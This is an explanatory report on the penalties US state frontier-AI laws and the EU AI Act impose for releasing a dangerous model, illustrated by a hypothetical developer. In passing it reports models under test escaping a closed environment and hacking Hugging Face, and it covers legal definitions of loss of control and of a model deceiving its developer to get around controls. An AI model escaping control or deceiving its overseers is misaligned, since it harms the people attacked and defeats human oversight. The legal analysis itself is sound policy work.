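# Penalties for releasing a dangerous AI model in breach of existing rules, and whether current law covers such releases

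## What counts as a release, a rule and a sanction

A company that releases a dangerous AI model in breach of a legal rule can face fines, court orders, the loss of its profits and, in principle, criminal charges. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. All three laws put duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The United States has no federal counterpart, and legislators were still debating one in mid-November 2026, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Older laws also apply to AI companies, especially those on consumer deception, public nuisance and negligence.

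"Dangerous" has a fairly narrow meaning in the American statutes. California's act (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is wider. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the European approach also covers disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

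### How a model reaches other people

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Releasing the model means letting people outside the company use that file, either directly or remotely.

Limited access is the most cautious form of release. The developer chooses who can use the model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. A public app opens the model to anyone with an account. A programming interface, or API, lets other companies build products that send requests to the model. In all three cases, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, so the developer can still add a filter, cut off a user or switch the model off.

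A developer can stop offering a model's weights for download but cannot recall copies people have already made. A court order to withdraw a model is therefore highly effective against an app but has little effect on an open-weight model.

California's statutory term for release is "deploy", which means letting anyone outside the company use, alter or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other programs. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill of January 2026, uses the same definition. Both definitions exclude access that a developer gives mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate the model. Selling a model to banks is therefore deployment, but lending it to an outside laboratory for safety tests is not. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers an early customer that uses the model for its own business and also reports faults,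 because neither text has a test for deciding which purpose is primary.

The European term is "placing on the market", meaning the first time a developer makes a model available in the EU. Under the definitions listed by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, supply in the course of a commercial activity counts whether or not anyone pays. The law firm BCLP gives examples in *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*: an API, a cloud service, a chatbot, a mobile app, or an upload to a public hub from which anyone can download the model.

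Internal use covers training, testing or running a model inside the company that built it. California's large developers must address the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of their assessments. In Europe the line between internal use and release is less clear. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds a model into its own system can be exempt from the rules if it uses the system only for certain internal processes, but this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

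Officials use the word "release" loosely. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. California sued OpenAI over this on 16 November 2026, and its complaint concerns "developing and testing" models without adequate safeguards, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Developing and testing are internal uses, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model. The lawsuit is good evidence of how states use their general powers against an AI developer, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat a release.

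Coverage also depends on who releases the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York a company that only hosts, licenses or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. The duties stay with the company that trained the model.

### Four kinds of rule that a release could break

Statutes state some duties explicitly. California, for example, requires a developer to publish a transparency report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. A developer that skips the report breaks the law even if the model is harmless, but one that publishes an honest report on time can release a dangerous model without breaching this particular duty.

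Other rules begin as a company's own document. In a safety framework, a developer sets out how it tests for severe risks, which results it treats as alarming and what protections it then applies. Large companies began writing these voluntarily. California now requires large developers to write one, publish it and comply with it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. A large developer that ignores its own framework therefore breaks state law. Legislators left most of the content to the companies, so a developer with a strict framework takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework. Developers may change their frameworks but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

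A regulator can also bind a single company through an order or an agreement. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under that agreement, a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent keeps the authority to halt a release, even one that the company's risk thresholds would allow. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If OpenAI's business arm released a model over the committee's veto, the state would have a strong argument that OpenAI had broken the agreement. The memorandum sets no fine for such a breach, so the court would have to decide the remedy. The memorandum also does not prevent a release that the committee approves.

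On 12 June 2026 the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Many arrangements between governments and AI companies, however, are not legally binding. The framework that the White House issued the same month, under which companies give the government access to models before release, is voluntary, so a company that stays out of it breaks no rule.

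Finally, every business has general duties to tell customers the truth, take reasonable care and avoid endangering the public. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, invoked these duties in September 2025, after parents had blamed ChatGPT for their son's suicide. "All antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). Such duties still apply under SB 53, whose own obligations are expressly cumulative with those under other law. General duties cover conduct that no legislator foresaw, but a developer may learn what reasonable care required only from a judge, long after the release.

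One release can break several of these rules. A developer that omits a safeguard its framework requires but tells customers the safeguard is in place has broken the framework and probably deceived the customers.

### What a sanction is, and who can ask for it

A sanction is a legal consequence that a court or regulator imposes for a breach. Five kinds matter here.

| Sanction | What it does | Who can ask for it |
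|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | The developer pays a sum to the state, without a criminal conviction | A state attorney general, in court; in the EU the Commission sets the fine itself |
| Injunction | A court orders the developer to do something or to stop doing it | An attorney general; in some situations a private person |
| Disgorgement | The developer gives up profits that it made by unlawful conduct | An attorney general, in court |
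| Market withdrawal | The developer stops supplying the model or recalls it | The European Commission; in the US, an attorney general who persuades a court to order it |
| Criminal punishment | A court convicts the offender and imposes a fine or prison | A public prosecutor |

State lawyers tend to ask for several sanctions together. In its suit against OpenAI, California wants injunctions, disgorgement, the return of money or property that the company acquired through unfair competition, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total penalty would depend mainly on how many violations the court counts. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has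 identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The frontier statutes are narrower about who may enforce them. Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty under California's SB 53, and the New York bill expressly creates no right for private people to sue over a violation. California does allow private action in one case, when an employer retaliates against an employee for reporting a danger and that employee's job is to assess or manage these risks. The employee can then ask a court for an injunction against the retaliation. Neither state's frontier law makes a breach a crime, so a prosecutor would have to charge the release under an older criminal offence.

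The European Commission has more direct powers. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, it can fine a developer without first going to court, although the Court of Justice may then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under *Article 93*, it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Damages compensate people for harm, whereas a state can seek a penalty for a breach even if it harmed no one. People who say that ChatGPT's actions harmed them have brought their own cases, including more than 30 over a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Reuters reports. A state can seek both damages and penalties, so the two can't be distinguished by who is suing. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, an injunction and disgorgement in a single complaint, according to PPC Land's *Florida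 sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Why the laws count computing operations and revenue

General duties apply to everyone. The frontier statutes apply only to some developers, and legislators picked those developers out by numbers.

California and New York define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic steps, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Its law presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ steps has "high-impact capabilities" and so belongs in the systemic-risk class.

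Legislators are concerned about what a model can do, and they treat the amount of computing in its training as a proxy for that. More computing has generally produced more capable models, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Capabilities are harder to predict. According to the preamble to the EU Act, in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, their full range may become clearer only once a model is on the market. Advance knowledge also matters in California, where officials revising the law's definitions must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

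A computing threshold excludes any dangerous model trained with less computing power. California's legislature found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, the first by 1 January 2027, but it cannot make the changes itself. EU law is more flexible. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class whatever its computing total, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

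California also uses a revenue threshold, applying its heavier duties only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The stated aim is to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how New York first defined large developers by computing and then switched to California's revenue test. The governor signed that change on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

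In both states, the main penalty clause covers only large developers, meaning those above the revenue line. A California company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must publish a transparency report, but SB 53 contains no civil penalty if the company fails to do so.

### The case of Developer D

A hypothetical company, Developer D, makes these laws easier to compare. D has $20 billion in annual revenue and sells access to a frontier model it trained in California, New York and the European Union. D's own published framework bars it from releasing the model without a certain safeguard, such as a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. D has released the model without that safeguard, but nobody has been hurt so far.

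A case against D would be straightforward in most respects. D's revenue is forty times California's threshold, selling access is plainly a release, and D wrote the rule it broke. It also still holds the weights, so it could switch the model off at any time. But there is no victim, which removes the most familiar reason for taking a company to court.

People who follow this area disagree about what the law could do to D. Some hold that the frontier statutes already supply the sanctions, because California punishes a large developer that breaks its own framework and the EU can fine D and have the model withdrawn. Others rely more on ordinary law, under which attorneys general can sue over deception or public nuisance and injured people can claim damages. Sceptics answer that hardly any of this law forbids the release itself, so a competitor with a weaker framework could sell the same model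 without the safeguard and without breaking the law. The Trump administration wants a light federal law to replace state sanctions, and has so far relied on voluntary arrangements for testing models before release. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone outside D could discover and prove that the safeguard is missing, and whether the penalty would matter to a company with $20 billion a year.

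## The case that US state laws on frontier models already supply the sanctions

Since 1 January 2026, it has been illegal in California for a large AI developer to break its own published safety promises. Before then, a company that ignored its safety framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a deception claim. Now California's Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause does not require proof of injury or proof that the company meant to break its promise. New York will apply nearly the same law from January 2027, and Illinois will phase in its own version between then and January 2028.

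Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get some power to check their claims. The defence of letting companies write the rule that binds them is that they know most about their own models, and that the models change faster than legislators can change the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that officials who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed.

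The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois version to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The comparison fits the reports that developers must publish, but it understates their duties, because a large AI developer must also do what its framework describes, while a company that sells shares mostly has to describe its business truthfully.

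### What SB 53 requires

The central duty is in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. As reproduced by AGORA, it requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The duty goes beyond disclosure because the developer must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework.

The framework must cover ten topics, several of which bear directly on a release. The developer must describe the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the protections it then applies, and how it reviews both before deciding to deploy. It must also cover outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance and the risks of internal use. The developer decides what to say on each topic. The law requires it to describe how it reviews protections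 before a release, but it can set a high threshold or describe the review vaguely enough to leave the final decision open.

A developer has 30 days to publish a change to its framework, so in principle it could drop a safeguard, release the model the next day and publish the new framework weeks later. It isn't clear that this would work. The Attorney General could argue that the published framework binds the developer until a new one replaces it, and the developer could respond that this reading would make the 30-day period pointless.

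The transparency report makes such a manoeuvre harder to hide. Frontier developers must publish one by the time they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It must give the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Because none of that shows whether the model is dangerous, large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part and what else they did to fulfil the framework. A system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model, can serve as the report if it contains all this.

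This duty has two weaknesses. The framework sets out how the developer decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report, which gives the developer considerable control over which updates count. Developers may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

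Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, but only if death or bodily injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

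These thresholds are high. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials took the view that the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 did not meet them. Under the definition, nobody has to report an AI model that breaks into a company and steals its data unless someone is injured, the damage passes $1 billion, or the model deceives its own developer in the way just described. This gap matters less for releases, because an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, whereas the framework and the transparency report bind the developer on the day of the release.

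Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Officials might learn of a worrying model from them months before its release, but SB 53 gives the office no power to hold the release back.

Finally, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as official documents such as system cards. A statement is exempt if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so good faith alone isn't enough. An executive who sincerely says that a filter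 is working, without having asked the engineers, has probably acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably.

SB 53 also protects the risk staff who are most likely to know about a breach. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, these employees may report a violation of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe one has occurred. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee every month on what it is doing about the report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

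### The penalty clause

Section 22757.15 is only two sentences long. In the copy that Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* last verified in December 2025, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty for any of four failures:

- it does not publish or send a compliant document that the act requires;
- it makes a prohibited false statement;
- it does not report an incident;
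- it does not comply with its own framework.

The word "compliant" helps the state because it allows a penalty for an incomplete report as well as a missing one. Breaking the framework is the failure that matters most for a dangerous release, and it is easy to overlook. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert from February, lists the other three failures but omits this one.

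The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to the ceiling of $1 million. The clause doesn't list factors for judging severity. It also doesn't define a violation, which could matter more because nothing else in SB 53 settles how to count them. A court might treat a release without a promised filter as one violation, one for every day the model stays on sale, or one for every customer.

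Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a rival, customer or campaign group can do no more than complain to the state. This protects developers from many private claims, but it makes enforcement depend on one office's budget and priorities.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents and be truthful about catastrophic risk, but only large developers face penalties under its penalty clause, and those penalties are financial. The law mentions injunctions only to protect employees who report dangers, so a lawyer seeking a court order to take a model off the market would have to rely on another law.

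### SB 53 in its first year

The clearest public accusation of a breach so far came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 in releasing its Astra models. According to the group, as reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. This is an allegation, not a finding, but it illustrates how the duties fit together. If OpenAI carried out the assessments under its framework, it should have summarised them in the transparency report. If it did not, it had nothing to summarise, but it may have broken a framework that promised them.

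California's November lawsuit against OpenAI seems to rely on laws other than SB 53, since the Los Angeles Times describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. This is limited evidence about whether SB 53 supplies a sanction, because the suit concerns a testing incident that the state had already placed below the act's reporting threshold. Still, no court appears to have applied the act's penalty clause yet, so the argument that it supplies a sanction rests on its text rather than on experience.

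The law might also change. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Neither proposal would raise the penalty or restrict a release. There is no clear sign that the legislature had adopted either by mid-November. On 10 November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to achieve.

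### New York's RAISE Act

New York's amending law of March 2026 repealed the original RAISE text before it took effect and replaced it with one that closely resembles SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some risky releases (Carnegie Endowment 2025), but the new text does not. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

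Most of the duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's almost word for word, and the differences tend to favour the state over the developer. A framework has to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics, while a Californian framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" them. A vague framework is therefore more likely to breach the New York law, at least on paper. Developers also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't extend the deadline by delaying a formal conclusion.

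The main novelty is a permanent supervisor, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which oversees New York's banks and insurers. The office will receive the reports, and the large developers will share its costs. Section 1429 of the General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*) lets the office adopt whatever regulations it needs to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could, for example, require developers to submit their frameworks or to supply more information after an incident.

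This makes New York's law more adaptable than California's, but the power is probably limited, because every example in the section concerns information. If an office tried to use it to set a safety standard for models or to forbid a release, critics could object that the legislature had authorised neither.

Section 1428 does look like a condition on release. It bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless the developer has a current disclosure statement on file with the office and has paid its share of the costs. The statement contains names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but nothing about the model's risks. As far as this section is concerned, a developer that has filed and paid can release a model however dangerous it is. The office can penalize a developer for a missing or false statement after notice and a hearing, without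 going through the Attorney General. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty as $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs, so a developer that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000 on top of those costs.

The Attorney General has to sue for penalties for the more serious failures. The list of these failures and the restriction to large developers are the same as in California, but the maximum penalties differ, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act leaves open whether a "subsequent" violation must follow a judgment on an earlier one or can be the second breach in the same case. It preserves a developer's right to argue that some other person or factor caused a harm. That argument could help in a dispute about an injury, but not against a charge that the developer ignored its own framework.

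### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its definitions and thresholds again follow California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its most important duty starts later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit obligations begin on 1 January 2028.

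The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies that later date only to the duties to write, publish and follow a framework and to have an independent audit. The transparency report, the ban on false statements and the 72-hour incident report have no separate date, so they appear to apply from January 2027, as do the employee protections and a disclosure statement much like New York's.

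In 2027, Illinois will require a large developer to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but will not yet require it to have a framework. In practice, the developer will have one because California requires it. The Illinois penalty section covers a failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" and contains no date, so the state's Attorney General could try to punish a company in 2027 for breaking the framework it wrote for California. The Attorney General would probably have to wait until 2028, however, because the legislature put that date in the sentence that creates the duty to comply.

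Illinois's penalty ceilings match New York's, and again only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Illinois also penalizes a fifth failure, not having the annual audit. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security is the supervising body. Developers send incident reports to both that agency and the Attorney General, whereas in New York the supervising office decides whether to pass a report on to the Attorney General.

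### One template in three states

Dunne (2026) says the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, also groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Law and duty | Who must comply | Enforcer | Sanction | Start date |
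|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California:** publish and follow a framework | Large developers | Attorney General, in court | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| **California:** transparency report, incident reports, no false statements | All frontier developers | Attorney General, in court | The same, for large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
| **New York:** publish and follow a framework | Large developers | Attorney General, in court | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
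| **New York:** transparency report, incident reports, no false statements | All frontier developers | Attorney General, in court | The same, for large developers only | 1 January 2027 |
| **New York:** disclosure statement | Large developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1,000 a day plus unpaid costs | 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois:** publish and follow a framework; annual audit | Large developers | Attorney General, in court | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2028 |
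| **Illinois:** transparency report, incident reports, no false statements | All frontier developers | Attorney General, in court | The same, for large developers only | 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois:** disclosure statement | Large developers | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees | 1 January 2027 |

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because a company that builds advanced models will offer them in these states too. There is some evidence that companies agree. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions a developer's governance framework expressly designed to fit all three laws.

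This strengthens the case for relying on state law. A developer can use a single framework in all three states, so breaking it once could expose the developer to action by three attorneys general, and none of the acts requires one state to reduce its penalty because another has already collected. But the three laws also share the same computing and revenue thresholds, and all let companies choose what to promise, so a developer that escapes one law will usually escape the others.

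### Developer D under the three laws

If a developer releases a model in California without the biological-weapons filter that its own framework requires, it breaches section 22757.12(a), which requires it to comply with that framework. Section 22757.15(a) penalizes the breach. The developer could hardly dispute what it had promised, because it had to publish the framework, but the state would still have to prove that the filter was missing.

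D also had to publish a transparency report on the day of the release, and each of its options carries legal risk. If D admits in the report that the filter is missing, the state can use that as evidence against it. If D claims that the filter is in place, it breaches section 22757.12(e)(1)(B), unless it believed the claim in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. Not mentioning the filter might be the best choice. Section 22757.12(c)(2)(D) requires a summary of the other steps D took to fulfil its framework, and D could argue that this doesn't cover steps it skipped. The Attorney General would reply that such a report is misleading, and I expect a judge's decision would depend heavily on how the rest of the report reads.

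No incident report is due yet, because the model has not injured anyone. If a court found that the developer had broken its own framework, made a false statement and produced a deficient report, and counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty in California would be $3 million.

D's liability in New York depends partly on when it releases the model. If D releases it in 2027, the missing filter breaches section 1421(1) of the General Business Law, and a false claim about the filter breaches section 1421(4)(a)(ii). A deficient report would breach section 1421(3)(b). For one breach of each kind, the maximum penalty under section 1427 would be $7 million if the second and third count as "subsequent", and $3 million if they don't. If D released the model in late 2026, New York's transparency duty probably never applied to that release, because the duty arises at deployment. The duty to follow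 the framework isn't tied to deployment, so D would probably breach it by keeping the model on sale without the filter after 1 January 2027.

D does not sell access in Illinois. If it started to in 2027, a false claim about the filter would breach section 10(f) of the Illinois act, and a deficient report would breach section 10(c)(2). The missing filter itself would not breach section 10(a) until January 2028. Section 25(a) sets the penalty for each breach.

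None of these penalty sections authorizes a court to order D to add the filter or withdraw the model. D could pay the penalty and keep selling, though an attorney general might then treat the continued sales as a further violation.

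## The case that the EU AI Act can fine a developer and withdraw its model

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission could ask Developer D to restrict, withdraw or recall its model, and could fine it for refusing. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois give their enforcers no comparable power over the model itself. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, described the Commission's powers to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. He said the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can get access to a model, evaluate it independently, require safeguards and "ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models placed on the EU market".

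That is a strong claim about the text of the law, but much less can be said about how it is applied. By late November 2026, the only formal power the Commission had visibly used was the mildest, a request for information.

### When a model is on the EU market

The act puts its duties on a "provider". Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* defines this as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market (first makes it available in the EU) under its own name. The company's home country doesn't matter, so a Californian company places its model on the EU market if it opens its API to customers in Paris, but not if it serves only Americans.

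It is harder to show that the act covers a model used only inside the company that developed it. According to Recital 97, quoted in *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used before their release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". Read alone, this means the act does not cover a model that no customer has used. The Commission reads the law more broadly, and told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks runs from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

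The two positions are compatible for a model that eventually reaches customers, because the developer's duties can then cover how it built the model as well as how it sells it. The dispute is about a model that never reaches them. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, says the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Benifei and three other members of the Parliament disagree, arguing that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the act is product legislation built around the idea of a market, so using its powers on an unreleased model "raises complex interpretive questions".

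This dispute doesn't arise when a developer releases a model to European customers, but it affects whether the Commission can step in before the release, when stopping a dangerous model would do the most good.

### What the developer of a systemic-risk model must do

All providers of general-purpose models have duties under Article 53, mainly to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, record serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي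 الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties.

The duty to mitigate matters most for a dangerous release because it does not depend on what the company has promised. A developer with a weak framework can comply with California's law by following that framework, but it could still break Article 55 of the EU AI Act if the framework leaves a serious systemic risk unaddressed.

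It is hard to know how much mitigation is enough. The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers reasonably foreseeable harm as well as harm that has already happened. But it has no threshold like California's 50 casualties or $1 billion, and Article 55 sets no level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model.

The Code of Practice is supposed to supply the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it in July 2025. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, is only for developers of systemic-risk models. A company that signs this chapter commits to set criteria for acceptable risk, assess the model against them, and use the results to decide whether to release it. It also agrees to reassess the risks after a serious incident and add safeguards if the risks are no longer acceptable. These commitments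 come closer to a rule against dangerous releases than anything in Article 55. The company writes most of its own criteria, much as it does in California, but in the EU the Commission can challenge criteria it considers too lax, because Article 55 applies whatever the company has written.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by the end of July 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed at all. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but has to convince the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. It also gives up a possible advantage if the Commission fines it, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The act doesn't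 specify whether these commitments should raise or lower a fine, but presumably a company that kept them would pay less and one that ignored them would not.

To fine a company that broke the Code, the Commission would have to show that the company had also infringed the regulation. The broken commitment would be evidence of that.

### From suspicion to a request for withdrawal

A case can begin with an alert from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can also act without an alert. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers'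 models.

The first formal step is usually a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documentation the developer was already required to draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending the request. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, identify the information sought, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for a wrong or misleading answer.

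If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92. This power is the biggest difference between the European system and the American ones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules in force since 10 August, lets officials demand API access and access to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would let it track the tests, which makes it harder to tune the model to the examiners' questions. The Commission may appoint outside experts after checking their ties to the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

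Article 93 then lets the Commission request three kinds of measure, and the conditions differ in a way that matters for a dangerous release:

- It can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54. These cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. Article 55, with the safety duties, is not on this list.
- It can request mitigation, such as a new filter, but only where its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
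- It can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The only condition in the text is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate".

Oddly, the most drastic measure has the fewest written conditions. A literal reader could conclude that the Commission must evaluate a model before asking for a filter, but not before having the model withdrawn. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this reading, and in practice the Commission would want test results before trying to remove a major product from the market.

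The Commission can request that a developer withdraw its model, but it can't switch off the company's servers. It relies on the threat of a fine to enforce the request. The developer can also offer, during the structured dialogue, to mitigate the risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

### Acting before anyone can use the model

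All this takes time, and a model can spread widely within days of its release. Article 5(3) of the procedural rules lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must first make a prima facie finding of an infringement (meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight), and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects.

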